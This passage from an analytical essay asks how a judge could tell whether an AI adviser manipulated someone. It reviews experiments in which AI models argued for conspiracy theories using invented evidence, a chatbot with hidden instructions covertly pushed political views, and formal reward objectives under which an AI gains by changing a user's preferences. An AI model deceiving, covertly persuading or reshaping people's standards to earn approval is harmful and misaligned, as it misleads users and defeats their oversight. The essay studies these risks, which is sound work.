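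The criticism affects what we can infer about the mind from choice blindness, but it does little to help the judge. If people keep quiet about a swap they have noticed, their silence is even less informative. Reluctance to speak up also doesn't easily explain the results a week later, when Strandberg's participants filled in a new questionnaire that didn't show the altered answers. Some may have wanted to look consistent, but they would have had to remember the planted answer to do so.

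Better questioning seems to help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the swapping procedure, but for some choices an expert guided participants through a description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The guidance may have worked partly by fixing the choice more firmly in memory, in which case it would be less useful to someone who asks Ana about her reasoning weeks later.

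### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Unlike choice blindness experiments, which involve no argument, the four experiments in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used persuasion to plant beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports the results from 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

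The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version but told it to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used four of the leading models of the time.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
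|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was instructed to convince.

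In the first two experiments, the models were on average about equally good at misleading people and at correcting them. In the first experiment, though, correction more often produced large shifts in belief. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The participants gave no sign of noticing anything wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and thought it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, slightly more than among those who talked to the debunking model. The second experiment gave similar ratings, though the difference in trust was too small to be sure of. Costello and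 colleagues suggest that the misleading model's task was more agreeable because it affirmed a theory the participants already found half credible.

What people would say in public changed much less. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, it rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Anyone judging by people's public statements would have missed most of these models' effect on their beliefs.

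Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the model not arguing for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to promote one. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

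The remaining effect came largely from a misleading selection of true statements. Belief in the theories rose by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments.

### Asking again after a correction

The researchers debriefed everyone in the misleading condition to correct any planted beliefs. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript and the persuader's instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one. Finally, they rated their belief again.

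One practical form of the outcome test is to tell the target how the influencer worked on her, give her the facts, and ask whether she still agrees. Most of the planted beliefs did not last after this kind of correction. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant, initially unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

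In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking model also received a correction, and they still believed the theory less afterwards. The correction mostly removed beliefs that rested on invented evidence and left the better-founded ones in place. This makes it far more useful than the ratings for judging whether a breach occurred. Approval is evidence against a breach only if people approve of honest influence more often than dishonest influence, and before the correction they approved of the misleading models slightly more than the debunking ones.

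So if Ana says unprompted that she is happy with her decision, the judge learns only a little, because people corrected only about half of the reversed moral and political opinions. If she still wants to sell after an honest correction, that is considerably stronger evidence that her belief does not depend on the adviser's tactics. If she changes her mind, that shows her belief depended on false or missing information, but not whether the adviser deceived her or made an honest mistake.

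But the correction was also persuasion. If it had only removed the first model's influence, people should have returned roughly to their original beliefs, but they ended up more sceptical than they began. Participants learned that the AI had misled them and heard the counterevidence in one sitting, so the results don't show which changed their minds. More seriously, the second model always argued for the truth. Since models could push beliefs in either direction, a dishonest correction might have worked just as well. The researchers could test this by giving some people a false correction and checking whether they abandon well-founded beliefs.

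The correcting model had the persuader's instructions, and nearly all the theories were false. A judge in Ana's case may not know whether her brothers are honest or whether the railway station will ever be built. Rebutting the adviser's false statements would also not address any effect it had by leaving things out.

Conversations in these experiments typically lasted between five and ten minutes, and the correction followed immediately. Ana has had thirty evenings of conversation, and has probably explained her decision to other people many times since, which could have made her belief firmer, judging by Strandberg's evidence. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Ana would have to admit that she had misjudged her brothers, and she may not believe the person who tells her so, particularly if the adviser has already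 warned her that someone would try to change her mind.

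## What would the person have believed without the influence?

A judge who can't rely on Ana's answers can use the counterfactual test, which compares her belief with the one she would hold without the influence. If the two are the same, the influence made no difference. If they differ, the simplest version of the test counts the influence as manipulation.

The judge first has to state a baseline, such as a month in which Ana used no adviser and otherwise lived as usual. If she is now 85% sure that she should sell, and would have been 50% sure at the end of that baseline month, the adviser raised her confidence by 35 percentage points.

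### The month that didn't happen

Ana did talk to the adviser, so nobody can observe the same month without that conversation. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors will see that she lives four years, but they will never learn how long she would have lived after the operation. At least half of the information they would need to calculate the effect on her is always missing.

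Ana's belief before the month, even if someone wrote it down, is a poor substitute for what she would have believed without the adviser. As Carroll and colleagues explain, people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, as when a news service keeps a reader informed. If the barn roof had collapsed in the second week, Ana might have decided to sell with no adviser at all. An adviser can also have an effect when her belief seems to stay the same. If rising land prices would otherwise have convinced her to wait, an adviser that kept her undecided affected what she believed.

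### What an average can hide

Researchers get around the problem by comparing groups. They decide at random who meets the influence, so that the two groups are alike on average, and then compare the groups' beliefs. This measures the average effect well, but it can hide what happened to individuals. Imagine that every 100 people in a large trial are made up as follows:

| Type of person | Number | Answer without the influence | Answer with it |
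|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes either way | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Says no either way | 30 | No | No |
| Moved to yes | 20 | No | Yes |
| Moved to no | 20 | Yes | No |

Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 say yes with or without the influence, 20 say yes only without it, 20 say yes only with it, and 30 say no either way. Then 50 people say yes without the influence and 50 say yes with it. The average effect is zero, although the influence changed 40 minds. A trial would have produced the same two figures if the influence had changed nobody, or if it had changed all 100 people, 50 in each direction.

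A difference between the groups narrows the range of how many minds the influence could have changed, but often not by much. If 70 out of 100 people say yes with the influence and 50 out of 100 say yes without it, the influence moved at least 20 people to yes. It could also have moved 50 to yes and 30 to no, so it changed between 20 and 80 minds.

Researchers can learn more by also asking everyone for their opinion beforehand. They can then detect an influence that moves people in both directions, because more people will change their minds in the group exposed to it than in the unexposed group. The researchers still won't know which of those people would have changed their minds anyway.

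Influence can plausibly move people's beliefs in opposite directions. The same argument can convince some listeners and annoy others, and an influencer can also try to push each person away from whatever she already thinks.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A recent experiment did exactly that. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

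- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

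The researchers counted movement towards whichever side the chatbot had argued. If they had averaged support for basic income instead, shifts towards it would have partly cancelled out shifts away from it.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, and the margin of error just reaches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 percentage point for the hidden argument and 21 for the open conversation.

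One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered it, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and some suggested topics. Even then, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. But even among people the arguments did reach, the effect was only about 0.068. The passages that named basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

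Timing may have contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while a hidden remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before that survey, the effect of the hidden remarks was about 0.10, though this comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not assign the openings at random. They cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

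The results suggest that influence has to be sparing to go unnoticed, which makes it weak. This chatbot was restrained, but the people it tried to influence still rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it.

However, an influencer can hide its purpose without hiding the topic. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Ana's situation is more like this one. She brought up the farm herself every evening, so her adviser didn't need to wait for an opening, but it concealed the commission.

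The small average shift also doesn't rule out large effects on individuals. An average of a twentieth of a point could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that one person in twenty, about 71 people in the hidden-argument group, moved by a whole point and the rest didn't move at all. If the remarks annoyed some participants into moving the other way, the chatbot must have persuaded more people to produce the same average. A government worried about elections may care mainly about the average, but a right against manipulation belongs to each person, so those 71 would have the same complaint however many others the chatbot had failed to persuade.

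### Good teachers and backup influencers

Even if a judge could observe both beliefs, a difference between them would not show a breach. If the lecturer's clinical trials took the student whose family sells a herbal remedy from 90% sure that it works to 5%, he changed her belief by 85 percentage points, more than twice as much as the adviser changed Ana's. A judge who measured only the difference would have to condemn the lecturer more strongly than the adviser. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection to proposals that class all intentional influence as manipulation. Such proposals would count software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what the student believes.

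The test can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the farm's buyer had an estate agent in reserve. If Ana had never used the adviser, the agent would have called on her every week, hinted that her brothers were hiding something, and left her just as sure that she should sell. Her belief would be the same with or without the adviser, so the test finds no effect. If the agent had gone first, with the adviser in reserve, the test would have found no effect from the agent either. This could become common if several companies sell advisers that take commissions from buyers, because each could point out that its customer would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

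The natural repair is to remove the agent from the baseline as well, but the judge needs a process test to know that the agent would have manipulated Ana. That is the reason for removing him and not her neighbour, who might also have talked to her more if the adviser hadn't been there.

Sometimes the person would have reached the same belief for good reasons without the influence. Perhaps Ana would have gone through the accounts in the spring and decided that she should sell. The adviser then left her with the belief she would have had anyway, but based on grief. Renzo's definition of manipulation covers this case, since it includes making someone do the right thing for the wrong reason. Comparing only her conclusions would miss the manipulation, so the judge would have to compare her reasons too.

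### Without the influence, but with what instead?

Something always fills the place of the influence that the judge takes away. Suppose we somehow knew how sure Ana would have been under four different baselines:

| Baseline for the month | How sure she would be that she should sell | Effect of the adviser, if she is now 85% sure |
|---|---|---|
| She talks to nobody about the farm | 50% | +35 points |
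| She uses a search engine, which mostly shows her land agents' pages | 70% | +15 points |
| She talks it over with her brothers | 30% | +55 points |
| She uses another AI adviser with no stake in the sale | 90% | −5 points |

All four answers can be correct at once. The adviser had a huge effect compared with the brothers but held her back slightly compared with its disinterested competitor.

Silence is an unrealistic baseline, however neutral it seems, because people rarely decide whether to sell a farm without talking to anyone. What would usually have happened is more realistic, but it may not be good. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media users might drift to the left or right, or become more polarised, without a given recommendation system. A judge who uses that drift as the baseline treats it as acceptable. Carroll and colleagues also ask whether the absence of such a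 system would mean posts in random order, the newest posts first, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Usual behaviour also changes over time. If most landowners consult an AI in ten years' time, Ana would usually get advice from another AI if she didn't have this one.

Of the possible baselines, advice from an honest adviser with no stake in the outcome is probably closest to what protection against manipulation should guarantee. But to work out what the person would have believed with that advice, the judge must already know what an honest adviser would have said.

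Experimenters also have to choose a comparison. The DeepMind researchers compared their AI with cards that argued for one side, so an AI that did no better than the cards could still have changed people's minds. Velez's control group used an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment measured what the hidden instruction added but not how using any chatbot for eight weeks affects people's opinions.

A judge can at least try several reasonable baselines. If they all show a large effect in the same direction, the choice of baseline matters less, but they don't in Ana's case.

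### Believing it because you went to Oxford

Most people would hold different beliefs about religion or politics if they had grown up somewhere else. If that were enough to show manipulation, hardly anyone's convictions would be their own.

A well-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote *An Elusive Concept*), who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone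 to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Some causes of a belief do bear on its truth. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

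Philosophers have offered several replies to Cohen's worry:

- Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply count it as luck that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it.
- Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs may all be reasonable. In such cases, she thinks, learning that your community caused your belief does not require you to become much less confident.
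- White suspects that the real worry is disagreement, because Cohen has found out that equally clever people think otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the lack of disagreement would not be reassuring.
- Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, holds that the argument from the causes of our convictions to their irrationality is simply a fallacy.

Vavova's own answer starts with a thought experiment. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help elderly patients, and leave convinced that they do. You then learn by email that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the participants, and that everyone in that half found the data compelling. The experimenters won't say which half you were in. It would be silly to conclude that you must have been in the half without cues because pets do help and you believe they do.

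She concludes that people should become less confident in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led to it. She does not require people to prove on independent grounds that they are not mistaken, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once.

By this standard, Cohen probably should have worried. He thought the two universities equally good, yet their students left with opposite views, so the mistake could easily have been his. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard's W. V. Quine was a spellbinding teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a dull one (Vavova doesn't claim that they were).

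Vavova's principle is advice for the person who holds the belief. A judge can't use it to decide whether anyone wronged her, since it can apply to Cohen even if nobody wronged him. But it does separate harmless causes of belief from troubling ones, which make error more likely. The undisclosed commission gives Ana a good independent reason for doubt, and she can't dismiss it by repeating what the adviser told her about land prices.

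### Would the influencer have argued for it anyway?

Cohen was troubled partly because Oxford might have taught him the distinction even if it had been unsound. The truth-sensitivity test builds on this concern by checking whether the influencer would still have argued for the claim if the claim had been false.

The idea resembles a condition that the philosopher Robert Nozick placed on knowledge. As Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) summarises it, someone knows a claim only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. The third requirement is the sensitivity condition. The truth-sensitivity test applies the same requirement to what the influencer argues:

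- **Nozick:** if the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- **Truth-sensitivity test:** if the claim were false, the influencer would not argue for it.

If Ana believes whatever the adviser argues, and the adviser would argue for selling in any case, then she would believe that she should sell even if selling were a mistake, so her belief fails Nozick's condition. If she checks the accounts herself, her belief can meet the condition even though the adviser fails the test.

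Nozick had to refine his condition to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she knows he is well, because she can see him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the refined version, which requires that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it *by the same method*. The grandmother meets this condition because if her grandson were ill, she would not come to believe he was well by seeing him.

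The truth-sensitivity test needs a similar refinement. Suppose that selling would have been a bad idea only if nobody had wanted the land. With no buyer there would have been no commission, so the adviser would have kept quiet. It would therefore pass the test, even though it argues for whatever earns it a commission. To avoid this, the judge should keep the adviser's instructions and incentives fixed and imagine a farm that Ana would be wise to keep, with an eager buyer still offering a commission.

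Sensitivity comes in degrees, and Bayes's rule shows what they are worth. Suppose the adviser recommends selling to 95% of owners who should sell and to 90% of owners who shouldn't. If Ana starts out 50% sure, its recommendation alone should raise this only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

If it recommended selling to 80% of those who should and only 10% of those who shouldn't, the same calculation would give 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 89%. The prosecutor's inquiry lies between these two, since it indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

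The plain counterfactual test judges the size of the influencer's effect, while the truth-sensitivity test judges the policy it was following. The verdicts can be opposite:

| Influencer | Effect on the target's belief | Would it have argued for the claim had it been false? |
|---|---|---|
| The lecturer on herbal remedies | Very large | No, if he follows the trials |
| The adviser, with an estate agent in reserve | None, compared with the agent | Yes |
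| The chatbot with hidden instructions | Tiny on average | Yes |

Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot two instructions that differed only in the words naming the side to argue. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. The side it took depended almost entirely on what each person already thought, and not at all on the merits of the policy.

An influencer with a bad policy has only attempted a breach if the target's belief never changed. Open advocates, such as barristers, commit no breach by arguing for a claim whether or not it is true, because they are entitled to do so. Ana's adviser was not an open advocate, so this exception does not cover him or her.

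*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives limited evidence that people are protected from manipulation because false claims are harder to argue for. In its experiments, human persuaders did worst when they argued for answers they knew to be false. Language models gained a smaller advantage from arguing for the truth, and that advantage may shrink further as they become more persuasive. It may not come from truth itself, because the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. A developer might therefore remove the advantage by training a model to favour a false answer.

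The truth-sensitivity test is practical to run when the influencer is an AI system. Nobody can rerun Ana's month, but a judge with access to the adviser can give other farms' papers to fresh copies of it and see what each copy recommends. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they replayed participants' old conversations to the instructed chatbot to see how often it would bring up basic income.

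### Values and honest mistakes

The test works only for claims that could be false. "Land prices will fall next year" is such a claim, but "you owe it to your father to keep the farm" may not be. Reasonable people disagree about what children owe their dead parents, so a judge can't describe a situation in which the claim is false without taking a side. One of the survey's questions, whether everyone should be guaranteed a basic income large enough to live on, has the same problem.

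The judge can still test the facts that an influencer uses to support a value, for example by asking whether the adviser would still have said that rents were falling if they had been rising. The judge can also change something that should make no difference, such as who pays the adviser. Suppose the adviser tells Ana to honour her father by selling the farm when the buyer pays it a commission, but by keeping the farm when a bank pays it to say that. Then the payer determines what the adviser says about her father. This test detects influencers who argue for whoever pays them, but not zealots, who would say the same thing whoever was paying.

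Mathematics causes a different difficulty. Pythagoras's theorem could not have been false, so we can't ask what a teacher would have said if it were. Instead, we can ask whether he would have taught a wrong formula just as confidently if the textbook had contained one.

Sincere error is a harder problem. The honest version of Renzo's Al has checked his evidence but is wrong about Clint's bomb. The test depends on what Al would do if his claim were false, and here it is false and he argued for it. Taken literally, the test fails anyone who argues in good faith for something untrue.

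The judge could instead ask whether Al would have argued for the claim if he had *believed* it was false. Al now passes, but so does Noggle's racist, who sincerely shares the fears he spreads, and so does an adviser whose makers trained it on exaggerated forecasts, as long as it "believes" them. An AI system might even start to pass because it has become worse at telling what is true. Training for persuasion made Wei's models worse at recognising claims they had made up.

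A better compromise is to ask whether the influencer would have argued for the claim if the evidence within its reach had pointed the other way. Al passes because he would have followed the evidence, and the zealot fails. The company with the exaggerated forecasts also fails if it had the correct figures and the judge treats the company and its adviser as one influencer. The judge must then decide how much evidence an influencer should have looked for, which is a familiar question in negligence cases.

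Every version of the test misses manipulation used to promote a claim that the influencer would have dropped had it been false. An adviser would pass, for example, if it advised owners to sell only when they should, but then kept mentioning their dead fathers until they agreed. The woman in Breakey's example, who kept quiet about fetal development, may also pass, because she might well have changed her mind if the evidence had been different.

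### Ana's two months

In the innocent version of the month, the plain test can easily classify the adviser as manipulative, because the adviser showed Ana accounts she had never studied and she might have stayed undecided without them. In the suspicious version, the test might classify the adviser as not manipulative, if the estate agent would have convinced her anyway or if she would have reached the same conclusion in the spring.

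Evidence about other owners helps only a little. Suppose the company had offered its adviser to a random half of 2,000 similar landowners, and 60% of that half came to favour selling, compared with 40% of the rest. Of every 100 owners with the adviser, 60 favour selling, and 40 would have done so without it. The adviser therefore changed the views of at least 20 of the 60. It could have changed the views of all 60, if the 40 who would have favoured selling without it are the same 40 who now do not. If the judge knows nothing else about Ana, the chance that the adviser made the difference in her case lies between one in three and certainty. That range spans one half, so a court could not decide from this evidence whether the adviser more likely than not made the difference.

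For the truth-sensitivity test, the judge would invent farms that the owners should clearly keep, with rising rents, a low offer and an approved railway station nearby. Copies of the adviser, with the commission still in place, would then talk to people playing the owners. If the copies mostly recommend selling, the adviser fails. The innocent adviser conceded Ana's point about rents, so it would probably do better, though one concession doesn't prove that it would ever have told her to keep the farm.

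The farms would have to be clear cases, and Ana's may not be one. Whether she should sell depends partly on how much the place means to her, which an invented file can't show. The hints about her brothers are easier to test, because whether they were hiding something is a matter of fact. The judge can give the copies letters and bank statements showing that a family's brothers are honest, and see whether the copies still hint that they aren't.

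## Do the tests agree when they are written as formal objectives?

So far the judge has tested the adviser after its conversation with Ana. A developer could instead build a test into the adviser's training by writing it as an objective, a formula that scores the adviser's behaviour. Training then adjusts the adviser to raise its score. The developer has to specify details that a test stated in words can leave vague, such as whose approval counts and when. We can then work out what a system would do if it became very good at satisfying the test.

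Most methods of training AI on human preferences assume that the preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change, and an AI whose actions can change it.

### A person whose standards can change

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. They add the person's state of mind, which gives the model five parts:

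- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person move from s and θ to s′ and θ′ when the AI takes action a.
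- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

θ includes beliefs, so the model covers changes in factual beliefs as well as in tastes. Carroll and colleagues are uneasy about this because it seems odd to say that someone has new standards when she has only learned something. But a developer who modelled beliefs separately would still have to decide how to score an action that a misinformed person likes. One option is to score it as she would if her beliefs were correct, but the developer would then need to know which beliefs are correct.

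A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal by the standard of θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_θ over the H steps the AI plans for. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by the standard of every θ the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original state of mind. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions differently:

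| | Showing him conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he later comes to like them, while influenced Bob wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing them. Always doing nothing is the best policy by original Bob's standard, but always influencing him is the best by influenced Bob's, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

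Suppose the AI has 30 steps, one for each of Ana's evenings, and Bob starts out in his original state. The totals depend on who keeps the score:

| Who scores every step | Constant influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −3,000 | 300 |
| Influenced Bob | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| Whichever Bob exists at that step | 2,800 | 300 |

In the last row, original Bob scores the first step of constant influence at −100, and influenced Bob scores the other 29 at 100 each. Over H steps the total is

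−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

and doing nothing brings 10H. With two steps, influence loses by 0 to 20. With three, it wins by 100 to 30. (The cut-off would be the same if doing nothing scored 0.) An AI that maximises Bob's approval as he goes along will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second can't return to the first. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, this way of scoring favours changing her, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. This holds even if she is easier to please but no better off by her old standards.

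If Bob's original views are used to score everything, the AI never gains by influencing him. But this protects Bob only because the AI met him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he already was one when they met, the same rule would use his conspiracist views for scoring, and the AI would keep him that way. If some chance event restored his old views, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again.

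The paper argues that, even if the scores are right, their moment-by-moment total shows that converting Bob is best only if a point from original Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. Original Bob might also say that he would have given a much lower score had he known how many steps would follow. Over 30 steps, a score below −2,600 for the first step would have been enough to prevent his conversion. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, original Bob could lower his again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

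### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. Six correspond fairly closely to outcome or counterfactual tests, and the other two combine elements of both. The fourth column assumes that Bob starts in his original state.

| Objective | Who scores the AI's actions | Nearest test | Does the AI influence Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
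| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Outcome test, present self | Yes, if H is more than 2 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Outcome test, self after the change | Yes, even if H is 1 | Ignores all her earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Outcome test, self before the change | No | Locks in the standards she started with |
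| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would probably have had without the AI | Counterfactual baseline, with those selves' approval | No | Gives up on improving her standards beyond that baseline |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the development of her standards unchanged | Counterfactual test | No | Forbids nearly all useful influence |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with an AI that plans only one step ahead | Outcome test, present self | No | Ignores later harm |
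| Privileged reward | One self that the developer chooses | Outcome test, often an idealised self | Only if the developer chooses influenced Bob | The developer must know whose standards are right |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Outcome test by all selves, with inaction as the baseline | No | May permit only inaction |

The fifth objective turns the plain counterfactual test into a rule. It permits a policy only if every possible sequence of cognitive states is exactly as likely as it would be if the AI always did nothing. The developer therefore needs to know what "doing nothing" means, which is the baseline problem again.

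In the last objective, "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which rules out any policy that at least one self likes less than inaction. The developer then picks a remaining policy such that no other remaining policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

Bob's case makes several of these objectives look safer than they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him, and he will hate being a poet if he becomes one. An AI that optimizes for his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though the unhappy poet he becomes would score this at −10 a step. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. Real-time reward, which did badly with Bob,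 does not lead the AI to push Derek into poetry.

Under the final-reward objective, the best policy keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently so that his ambitious self returns in time to score the poetry. An influencer could game an outcome test in the same way if they can foresee when the person will be asked for approval.

A system that plans only one step ahead won't run a slow campaign of persuasion, but it also ignores the delayed costs of its choices. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines earn more approval at first, then leave the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. No planning horizon is safe for both this reader and Bob.

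Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad result in all three cases, but only by recommending what would have happened without any influence. ParetoUD also gives a veto to possible selves whom few people would trust with one. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob can block a course in checking sources, even if the real Bob wants the course and never becomes a conspiracy theorist.

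Real systems may already resemble the riskier objectives. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to final reward, and can earn higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information from her.

None of the eight is a process test. Bob can score the act of showing him conspiracy theories, but in this model he can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another. He can't say that he would accept becoming a conspiracy theorist if good evidence convinced him, but not if the AI flooded his feed. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a richer model could let people express such preferences.

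### The same numbers for Diana

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge would energise her, and she would then score nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the nudge changes her exactly as the conspiracy theories change him. Any rule based only on the mathematics must therefore treat the two cases alike. No such rule can imply both that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other AI should leave Bob alone.

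Carroll and colleagues grant that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Requiring the trainer to respect tired Diana's wishes would avoid the conflict, but applied consistently, that rule would also exclude a good deal of teaching and therapy that people resist at first and are later glad of.

A more promising reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Perhaps the conspiracy theories are false, or Diana hired the trainer for this purpose. A model that included such facts could give different results for the cases. But someone would have to decide which facts to include, and the obvious candidates are the ones used in process tests. The same problem arose with the convert and the woman from the commune.

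### Conditions on how a person may change

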